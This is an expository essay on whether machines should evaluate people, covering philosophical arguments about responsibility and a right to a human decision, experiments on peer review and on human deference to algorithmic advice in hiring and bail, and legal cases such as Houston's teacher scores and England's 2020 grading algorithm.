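One objection is that people often apply standards they didn't set. A judge applies statutes she didn't write, and an examiner follows the exam board's marking scheme, but neither is a scapegoat. Walton can accept this, because he asks who set each standard and with what authority, not whether the person applying it invented it. The exam board can explain and change its scheme, but nobody at the firm can explain why the tool favours one kind of career history over another, because nobody chose that preference.

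The same is true of many human habits, though. A firm's recruiters may have favoured talkative people for thirty years without anybody deciding that they should. Walton's condition therefore applies to all evaluators. The employer who sets her own weights for speed and training meets it better than those recruiters do, even if software does all the ranking.

### What evaluators owe the people they judge

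Someone who receives an unfavourable verdict may think she is entitled to know why. One argument is that a person can't correct a mistake, or do better next time, unless she knows the reasons for the decision. Since opaque machines can't give those reasons, people should not let them make decisions that call for an explanation.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), objects that public authorities make many decisions without giving reasons, as when an appeal court declines to hear a case. He adds that machine decisions also have reasons behind them, because people chose the system's purpose and training data. But these reasons explain why the tool was built a certain way, not why applicant 4 came second. She would learn more from a system that reported which missing qualification would have changed the result. If such reports are accurate, a better machine would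 meet the demand for reasons.

A claim to respect is harder for a better machine to satisfy. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that it remains even if a machine always reaches the conclusion that human experts would have reached:

1. Some people, such as judges and doctors, have a duty to treat those in their care with "recognition respect", the respect due to every person as a moral equal.
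2. When a decision will change someone's life, this requires a person to make the decision her own, aware of what it means for that life.
3. A machine cannot do this, and neither does a person who only reports its output.
4. So leaving such decisions to machines is disrespectful, even when they are correct.

Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She thinks handing over such decisions also diminishes the people who should have made them. A judge who must pronounce a harsh sentence has a chance to ask whether the law is just, and may lose that chance if she merely passes on a program's result.

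Huq doubts that dignity is a reason to prefer human decision-makers. A welfare claimant may have to explain her failings to a powerful stranger who decides her case in a few minutes and may dislike her. She might find an impersonal machine less humiliating. Susienka thinks that people who make life-changing decisions should be emotionally affected by them, so she could reply that this official also fails in his duty. But if so, a human decision does not guarantee respect, and rushed officials will rarely show it.

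Susienka's argument also covers fewer decisions than Robbins's, because it depends on duties that come with a relationship. The warehouse has hardly any relationship with ten strangers who have applied for a job, but much more of one with a supervisor facing dismissal after twenty years.

She also claims that people deserve a judgement about their own case and not a report on others like them, because probabilities contain no information about an individual. The claim about probabilities is too strong. When two applicants take a structured interview, the one who scores higher has a 64% chance of being the better performer, so the scores provide some information about those two people, though it is weak. Human recruiters also generalise from people they have met before.

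A narrower version of the point is more convincing. Huq discusses a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend walking past sees that it is blue, while the owner, elsewhere, infers that it is probably blue. If the screen turns out to have been another colour, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake suggests a problem with her eyesight. Only the friend's belief depended on the screen's colour at that moment. Similarly, if a tool marks applicant 4 down because people from her postcode tend to leave early, nothing about her own conduct could have changed the result.

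Huq thinks this difference matters when the state punishes or blames people, because punishment deters only if it depends on what they did. He is less concerned about predictions, and notes that a machine can use evidence about the individual while a person relies on statistics. Applicant 4 could therefore object to the use of the postcode without objecting to the use of a machine.

### A right to a better decision

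Huq's case against a right to a human decision concerns state decisions that give people benefits or coerce them, but much of it applies to employers. He begins with a woman in Arkansas called Catherine Taylor. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she was denied federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into her case. It is natural to conclude that people like her have a right to a human decision. Huq draws a different conclusion:

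1. People want human decisions because they want accuracy, fairness, attention to their reasons, and limits on the power of institutions.
2. Human decisions do not serve these aims better than machine decisions in general, and sometimes serve them worse.
3. So these aims support a right to good decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

He calls the result a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) summarises his position as a right to better decisions by humans or machines. Susienka cites him as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but he concludes the opposite.

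On Huq's view, the main question about Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her. An error does not prove that it was flawed, since every system makes some errors, including criminal trials. Letting a person correct the machine's mistakes can also add new ones. When the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. (Differences are not necessarily mistakes, as Huq acknowledges, and the evidence on human overrides of machine advice is a separate matter.)

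Appeals can have the same effect, because the people who appeal are not always the ones the machine treated wrongly. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a program grades 1,000 students and its only mistakes are 50 grades that are too low. A hundred students appeal, of whom 20 deserve a higher grade. A teacher raises 16 of those 20 grades, but also 20 of the other 80. The number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 54 (50 − 16 + 20). With four undeserving appeals for every deserving one, the review reduces errors only if the teacher is more than four times as likely to grant a deserving appeal as an undeserving one.

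This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A school might accept 20 undeserved passes to save 16 students from wrongly failing, but a court would be less willing to accept a similar trade if it meant releasing dangerous people. For a first-round job application, a successful appeal may require only one more interview. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose giving individuals a right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulating whole systems. The two approaches can complement each other, because a vendor can learn from individual objections about problems that an audit of average performance misses.

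Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automation can change the nature of a decision rather than improve it, because automated systems often rely on what they can count and leave out the rest. A warehouse manager who used to ask which applicants would be patient with new staff may end up asking only who will stay a year. This objection applies less to language models, which can read the parts of an application that nobody can count, but it still applies if the firm tests the model only on how well it predicts who stays.

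Huq accepts two limits that bring him closer to Robbins. He would not use machines where there is no good measurable quantity to predict, such as when evaluating employees if nothing measurable tracks their job performance. He also excludes decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements. He says machines could make hiring decisions, but under the first limit the employer would need a good measure for the particular post. A firm that can't say how it would recognise a good supervisor could not use Huq's argument to defend its ranking tool.

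### Human verdicts are no easier to verify

Defenders of machine evaluation can reply that the efficacy argument applies to people too. A recruiter with no stated standard is as hard to check as a tool without one, so the difficulty of verifying verdicts is no reason to prefer people. This reply seems sound. Huq adds that other people's minds are also black boxes, and in some ways a machine is easier to examine. A recruiter does have the advantage that someone can question her and she can answer for what she says, but this is the argument from responsibility again and doesn't depend on how hard her verdict is to check.

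Another possible reply is that when no right answer exists, choosing takes authority rather than skill. If applicants 4 and 7 are on a par, the warehouse's owner may pick either, and neither applicant can say she chose wrongly. A software vendor has no such authority over her warehouse. But she could use her authority to toss a coin or let the software decide. The reply therefore leaves the choice of method with her, and doesn't rule out a machine.

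A better reason to prefer people is that an applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try other firms, but applying elsewhere won't help her if every firm uses the tool that misjudged her. However, using a variety of tools might also solve this problem.

### Uncertainty about what is better

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that good decision-makers often don't know what they are aiming at, and that this damages the main argument on each side of this debate. Both sides tend to assume that they do know. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge. Real judges can know every fact of a case and still be unsure what they ought to do, which Cox calls normative uncertainty.

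An invented case shows how this affects explanations. A judge thinks it 60% likely that she ought to give offenders what they deserve, and 40% likely that she ought to do whatever most reduces crime. Prison would make this offender more likely to reoffend. She rates three sentences out of ten on each view:

| Sentence | Desert (60%) | Reducing crime (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 10 | 0 | 6 |
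| Community sentence | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fine | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The community sentence has the highest average, so it is a reasonable choice for someone in her position, though it isn't the best sentence on either view. If she defends it in her written opinion purely as what the offender deserves, or purely as a way to reduce crime, she leaves out her actual reason, which is that she was unsure.

People who oppose machine judges often demand an explanation that matches how the judge reached the decision. Cox argues that conscientious human judges, even those with no bias to hide, will not generally provide one either, so this demand is no reason to prefer them to machines. Her argument also weakens Robbins's claim that people can disclose the considerations behind their evaluations. A judge could make her explanation match by admitting her uncertainty in the opinion. However, the offender would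 then learn only that the sentence was her safest choice, when he may have wanted to know why it was right.

Cox then turns to the promise of better machine decisions. Designers usually have to give a machine its objective in advance. Suppose they share the judge's doubts but pick the more likely view and program the machine to give offenders what they deserve. It will choose prison, even though prison scores zero on the other view, which they think has a 40% chance of being right. Cox objects that this method ignores what is at stake if the designers picked the wrong view.

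She also objects that it violates dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option when another is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. If two community sentences are equally deserved, but only one includes drug treatment that would reduce reoffending, a program that considers only desert has no reason to prefer the one with treatment. Anyone who gave even slight credence to the view that sentences should reduce reoffending would prefer it.

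The designers could respond by programming in both views, with the 60% and the 40%. The machine would then choose the community sentence, preferring the version with treatment. This partly answers Cox, who says only that fixed objectives *can* prevent a machine from taking such doubts into account. But the percentages would stay the same until somebody changed them, while a judge might revise hers after hearing the offender speak. The calculation also assumes a common scale for desert and crime reduction, which may not exist. The judge's own calculation makes the same assumption, so this objection too does little to favour either side.

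Employers can have doubts of this kind too. An employer who is unsure how much speed should matter will still be unsure after buying a tool, but she will stop noticing her doubt because the tool gives a definite answer every time.

### Which arguments would survive better machines

Some of these arguments would fail if machines improved. In the table, a reliable machine nearly always gives the verdict that an accepted standard requires. An accountable machine is one that people could hold responsible as they do one another, if Wilby is right that this is possible.

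| Argument | If machines became reliable | If machines became accountable | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Survives | Fails | A person who vouches for verdicts, or a ban where nobody can |
| Control over criteria | Survives | Survives | Human choice of criteria |
| Answerability | Survives, and becomes more pressing | Weakens | Human choice of criteria |
| Recognition | Survives | Uncertain | A ban on machine decisions in some high-stakes relationships |
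| Entitlement to reasons | Survives unless the machine also explains itself accurately | Survives on the same condition | An explanation and a right of appeal |
| Correction of mistakes | Mostly fails | Survives | A right of appeal |

The entry for answerability is a compromise. Walton allows that a sufficiently capable future system might supply the judgement he requires, but insists that it could answer only for its own acts, not for the employer's decision to use it. On recognition, Susienka doubts that AI will ever bear the weight of a decision. She also questions whether, even if it could, people should pass their duties to an agent that does not have the same relationships.

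Control over criteria would still matter if a tool were perfectly reliable and could be blamed for its mistakes. A tool is reliable only relative to a standard. If it applies an employer's idea of a good supervisor without error, it can't show her that the idea is a poor one. Being able to blame the tool afterwards would not give her back the choice of criteria.

These arguments do not easily support a general ban on evaluative machines. The moral agency argument would support one only if nobody could ever vouch for an evaluative output, but people can do so when they have a standard or have judged the case themselves. The argument from recognition does support a ban, but mostly in courtrooms and hospitals. On the strongest arguments, employers may use the machine for ordinary hiring, but people must choose what it looks for.

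A right of appeal is a weaker protection than it may seem, because an appeal against a mistake doesn't have to go to a person. If the tool missed applicant 4's forklift licence, a second program could find it. But if she thinks the warehouse is wrong to value speed above patience, no program that applies the warehouse's criteria can help her. She needs to reach someone with the authority to change those criteria.

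## Experiments on human evaluators with and without machine advice

An applicant who reaches someone with the authority to change a verdict still depends on how well that person judges. Researchers have tested how well people judge by giving the same cases to separate groups, and by showing a machine's advice to some evaluators but not others.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of the papers that researchers submit. Several reviewers score each paper, and a more senior "area chair" recommends whether to accept it. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently, and in 2021 their successors repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the first experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin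 and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | Left out | 118 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
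| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Committees in the 2021 experiment accepted 22.7% of papers on average. Two committees choosing papers at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed on fewer, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had used the other committee.

The 2021 disagreement rate counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, although no committee decided on them. Without them, the rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%. Many of the withdrawn papers had probably received bad reviews from both committees, so the rate that includes them may be closer to the truth.

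If every paper has one correct decision, 23% disagreement means the committees were right at most 88.5% of the time on average, and possibly much less. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree and still choose badly. They also think some inconsistency may be useful. If committees are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper loses out everywhere.

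Many of the disagreements concerned close cases. In 2021, area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the responses, the area chair or a senior colleague called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they said that the other committee had been right. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though the members of each agreed among themselves.

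The committees were worst at picking the best papers. One selected 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. An employer who wants the single best of ten applicants faces the same difficulty, even if several experienced recruiters could agree on which applicants are good enough.

### Shared and personal opinions

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper. They split the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* into three parts:

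score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is a reviewer's general generosity, and *e* is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

This estimate may be too low. Cortes and Lawrence note that the average scores of the two committees had a correlation of 0.55, close to the 0.50 that they derive from their model. But 0.50 is what the model implies for two individual reviewers. When three reviewers' scores are averaged, some of their personal differences cancel out, so the model implies a higher correlation between committees of three:

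1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The committees agreed less than that. If the true correlation is 0.55 and reviewers form their opinions independently, personal opinion makes up about 70% of the variation in a single score. The gap may arise because reviewers of the same copy discuss it and bring their scores closer together. The model would then count an opinion shared within one committee as a quality that every reviewer would see.

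Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective quality", but reviewers can also share a prejudice. For evidence from outside the committees, they counted each paper's citations about seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace to another publication, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

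Citations are an imperfect proxy for quality, since a paper can be influential because it is fashionable. The accepted papers also all had fairly high scores, and this range restriction weakens any correlation. Even so, the scores gave readers little help in choosing among the accepted papers.

### Biased advice about job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when a machine recommends some job applicants over others. The 528 participants were US adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they did not have to be recruiters. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three applicants to interview.

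Two of the applicants were White men and two were men of one other race. For these four, the researchers chose work histories that separate raters had scored as similar in quality. The fifth applicant's experience was for a different job. Anyone who left him out had to choose two applicants from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants did the first round without advice. In later rounds they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, although the researchers had set them. Some recommendations were balanced, some were moderately biased, and some favoured only one group. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. The table leaves out the moderate cases and gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more White applicants than others:

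| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only applicants from the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants who thought the recommendations were poor also largely followed them. For high-status jobs, these participants were 45% less likely to prefer White applicants when the recommendations favoured only non-White applicants than when they had no advice.

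Because the four main applicants were about equally qualified, following the recommendations never meant choosing a clearly worse person. Someone with a minute for each résumé might reasonably use a recommendation to break a tie. The experiment shows that advice can sway close decisions, but not how often people would follow it against strong evidence. The system never recommended the unqualified fifth applicant, and the researchers excluded the 345 of 2,300 rounds in which participants chose him. They dropped another 429 rounds because of a mistake in some of the recommendations.

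Letting the machine break ties is still harmful if it always favours the same race. But a participant who chose two White applicants in one round could point to good qualifications for both, and the researchers could see the bias only by comparing many rounds.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues from an experiment by Wilson and colleagues that people cannot adequately identify and correct such biases, so rules that call for a human in the loop fall short. "Cannot" may be too strong, because the researchers did not ask participants to look for bias and told them the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and saved time. But recruiters in a hurry may not be looking for bias either, so an employer can't assume that the person making the final choice will remove it.

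### A risk score at bail hearings

Judges seem to follow machine advice less closely. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A program used people's age and criminal history to predict whether they would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then recommended cash bail or release without a deposit. The trial randomised whether the judge saw this advice in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

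The judge agreed with the machine's advice in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

To find out whether decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, here the unknown behaviour of people whom the judge did not release without bail. Randomisation solves part of this problem, because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, with these invented results:

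| | Released without bail and behaved | Released without bail and misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the advice | 600 | 150 |
| Judge saw the advice | 580 | 140 |

The advice prevented ten mistaken releases. It also led to 20 fewer correct releases, so 20 more people had to pay bail needlessly. The judge therefore made ten more mistakes with the advice than without it. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many people paid bail needlessly in total, or who they were.

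In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistakes for any of the three kinds of misconduct. They used interim data, so the final results may differ. They also estimated that if the court had simply followed the program, more people would have had to pay bail needlessly. For violent crime, the program would have made more mistakes overall than the judge. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

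*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, likewise found little overall effect. But it found hints that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk, and stricter towards men whom the program rated as risky. Opposite changes like these can offset each other and leave only a small average effect.

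According to the review *Man and Machine* (2026), AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the effect may be much larger in marginal cases. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright suggests that this is because a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. Similarly, a recruiter might follow a software ranking because she can blame the software if her hire does badly.

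McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same. This suggests that an employer who shows recruiters "80% likely to stay a year" may influence them more by adding "strong candidate", although the label contains no new information about the applicant.

### Judges who override the advice

Human review can improve on a machine only if people overrule it in the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using judges' pretrial decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The decisions were made between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and often overrode the recommendation.

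A lenient judge will usually see more misconduct than a strict one because she releases more people, even if she predicts risk equally well. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70 with the lowest risk scores.

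The judge would have jailed some of those 70, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Cases went to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more of the low-scoring defendants than others did. The researchers used the trend across these judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released all the low-scoring defendants.

They found that overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than chance.

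The successful judges seemed to make good use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, so employers may not be able to pick their best overseers by seniority.

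Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from hiring. A 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations made worse hires.

The results from the two courts appear to conflict, because the algorithm did worse than the judge in Dane County and better than most judges in the other city. The two studies involved different programs and judges, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Dane County formula's recommendations as given, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. In the cases where the judge did not see its advice, the formula recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge demanded it 25.2% of the time. Angelova and colleagues instead set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. A program can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many or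 too few of them, so a test of its recommendations may give a different result from a test of its ranking.

Both studies also depend on an agreed standard for a good decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge could not defend a bad override by saying she had another aim. But a recruiter who overrules a tool because she values patience more than speed may be right, even if the person she hires scores lower on the firm's preferred measure.

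### Telling deference from agreement

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, is easiest to see when the right answer is known. If a program flags a bag as containing a knife and an officer agrees, but the bag is empty, the officer relied too much on the program. Researchers can repeat this with many bags and count how often officers accept the program's mistakes.

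Evaluative outputs may have no list of mistakes to count. Suppose a recruiter accepts the warehouse tool's verdict on 80 of 100 applications. The firm's records would look the same whether she read those 80 carefully and reached the same conclusions or clicked "accept" without reading them.

An experiment can measure how much a tool's verdicts influence a recruiter. Her firm could give the same 100 applications she reviewed to similar recruiters who do not see the verdicts. If she agreed with the tool on about 80 and they agree on only 60, seeing the verdicts raises agreement by about 20 cases in 100. The comparison group should have as much time as she had and the same chance to reconsider, because people sometimes change their minds without advice.

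But advice that changes a verdict may also improve it. The tool may have drawn the recruiter's attention to applicant 4's night deliveries for the food bank, which the other recruiters missed. In that case she was right to change her mind. In Dane County, researchers could compare the judge's decisions with later misconduct to see whether the advice helped. A firm with no accepted measure of a good supervisor can find out that the tool changed 20 verdicts, but not whether any of them improved.

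One way for the firm to learn more is to plant clearly wrong advice, using résumé pairs in which the stronger applicant is known, like those of Castleman and colleagues. If the tool appears to recommend the weaker applicant and the recruiter agrees, she has relied on it too much.

For close cases, the firm can test its recruiters by reversing the advice for half of them. It could take old applications, so that nobody's job is at stake, and tell half of the recruiters that the tool prefers applicant 4 and the other half that it prefers applicant 7. If nearly everyone in each group agrees with the advice they received, the advice has decided the outcome. Neither choice has to be wrong, since the applicants may be on a par, but the recruiters' agreement would give the firm almost no independent evidence that the tool's ranking is sound.

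Wilson and colleagues did something similar by having the advice favour White applicants in some rounds and other applicants in the rest. This let them detect the advice's influence even though the applicants were equally qualified and there was no right answer about whom to interview.

### Attempts to reduce deference

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing applicants, to see whether it would reduce bias. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, and employers use similar ones to teach staff about unconscious bias. Taking it first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, for example by making participants more likely to choose Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs. But none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the evidence that the test helps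 is weak.

Public pressure can make people follow a machine more closely without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates among defendants hardly changed. An employer who warns recruiters that they will be blamed for bad hires may get a similar result if recruiters think following the tool is the safest way to avoid blame.

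Giving people more information has had mixed results. Wilson and colleagues report from earlier research that explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance, depending on their type, and are more useful on difficult tasks. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

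A firm could also ask recruiters to record their own verdict before they see the tool's. This would show every case in which they changed their minds, and the first verdicts would remain independent of the tool. But recruiters would have to assess every application themselves, which would remove most of the time saved. It would take less time to hide the tool's verdict on only a random tenth of applications. With 1,000 applications, the firm would get 100 independent verdicts to compare with the tool's.

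Recording a verdict first could also make recruiters too stubborn. Very few of the area chairs at NeurIPS said the other committee had been right, even after reading its reviews. A recruiter who has already committed to a verdict may ignore a good reason from the tool as easily as a bad one. The firm would need an outcome or agreed standard to tell which problem is worse.

### What people find acceptable

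Many people prefer human decisions regardless of these results. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 US participants about one of four situations each. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for a person or an automated system to make the assessment:

| Situation | Found human assessment acceptable | Found automated assessment acceptable |
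|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for people was statistically significant in every situation except medical insurance. Participants who favoured human assessment said people can recognise social skills, allow for unusual circumstances and see that somebody has changed. Others worried about human prejudice and moods, and valued automation for its speed and apparent objectivity.

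The participants judged descriptions of imaginary systems and had no results to compare, so their ratings are evidence of what people want, not of whether human verdicts are more often correct. An employer still has good reason to care about what people want. Someone may also accept a human decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as wanting a person to hear her side. She could reasonably still want this after learning that most judges in one city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

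## Court cases and laws on machine evaluation of people

An applicant's legal right to a human decision, or to an explanation of a machine's decision, depends on where she lives, who decided and how much of the decision a machine made. The clearest ruling on whether people must be able to check a machine's evaluation of them came from a dispute over teachers in Texas.

### The Houston teachers

From 2011, the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly by their pupils' test results. It licensed a statistical system called EVAAS from the software company SAS. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains how a teacher got her score:

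1. The system compared the average growth in her pupils' test scores with the statewide average for that grade or course.
2. Dividing the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave her "Teacher Gain Index".
3. An index of 2 or more put her "well above" average, and one below −2 put her "well below". There were three categories in between.

The index is the estimate divided by its standard error, so it depends on how certain the estimate is as well as how far the pupils fell short. Suppose two teachers' pupils both fall 3 points short, with standard errors of 1.4 for the first teacher and 1.6 for the second. Their indexes are about −2.1 and −1.9, which puts the first teacher "well below" average and the second only "below", perhaps just because the first taught more pupils.

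These categories affected teachers' jobs. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% in 2014–15. In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district denied dismissing anyone on scores alone, but the court found evidence that it had, including termination letters that gave low scores or a lack of student progress as the reason.

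The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. They could not check the scores because SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not audit the results. A teacher received a list of her pupils and the share of their instruction she was responsible for, but not the data and equations she needed to recalculate her score. The teachers' expert had much better access to the code but still could not reproduce the scores.

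Known mistakes were also difficult to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without access to the data behind every teacher's score.

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law, and most of these teachers had a legally protected interest in keeping their jobs. Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court ruled that this denied them due process. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument, since a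 second laboratory can at least retest a urine sample if someone keeps it.

The district replied that due process did not entitle the teachers to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said that a public body which cannot disclose how it reaches such decisions has to give up the policy. The district also called the score one factor among several. He did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district itself used to define an ineffective teacher. (He noted a Wisconsin case in which a risk score did not violate due process because it had not determined the sentence.)

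Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that the software had calculated a score correctly, by SAS's own method and from the right data. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, and the teachers lost on that question. They argued that the scores were biased, volatile and at odds with other measures of teaching. But the Constitution required only that the system be a rational means to a legitimate end, and Smith held that a government may use a blunt tool that produces only marginal results. One of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores correlate with effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test scores.

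On this reasoning, a district could publish its code, let every teacher recalculate her score, and still dismiss people based on a measure with poor construct validity. The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their own ratings of classroom teaching with the scores. Smith rejected this claim too, because it did not fit the law on equal protection. If the allegation was true, however, the supervisors' ratings were not an independent check on the machine's scores.

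His ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial and dismissed the others. The parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

The ruling would not help applicant 4 with the warehouse's ranking. Due process limits what public bodies do, and she has no protected interest in a job she has never held.

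### England's grades without an exam

England cancelled its exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, did not have test results for students as Houston did. It asked schools for the grade each student would probably have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual published its method, whereas Houston's was secret.

In larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the teachers' ranking of students but not the teachers' grades. It took the grades that the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject, adjusted them for the current students' results in previous exams, and assigned them in order of rank. If this produced two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds for a class of 20, the student ranked third would get a B, even if her teachers were sure she deserved an A. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private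 schools because they had more such classes.

On 13 August, students learned that the algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that universities use for admission. After four days of protest, the government gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Students had threatened legal action, but the government changed the grades before any court ruled on the algorithm.

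Anyone with the data could have repeated Ofqual's calculation, so the grades could have met Smith's narrow test of accuracy. But each grade was an estimate of how a student would have done in an exam that no one in the year group sat, so without further assumptions the share of correct grades could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

Ofqual tested its algorithm on data from 2019, when students had sat exams. It had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. This made the test too easy, since no teacher could have known the exact order in advance. Even a perfect test would only have shown how often the algorithm was right, not whether the student ranked third would have got an A. Under the original appeal rules, she also could not appeal on the ground that her teachers had ranked her too low.

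The teachers' grades were just as hard to check individually. After the reversal, about 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. Teachers had probably been more generous than examiners on average, but the totals can't show which students benefited. The reversal did stop students from losing university places because of their school's past results.

Ofqual had also argued that its grades were not automated decisions under data protection law, because teachers and exam boards took part. The EU's highest court later considered a similar defence from a credit agency.

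### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

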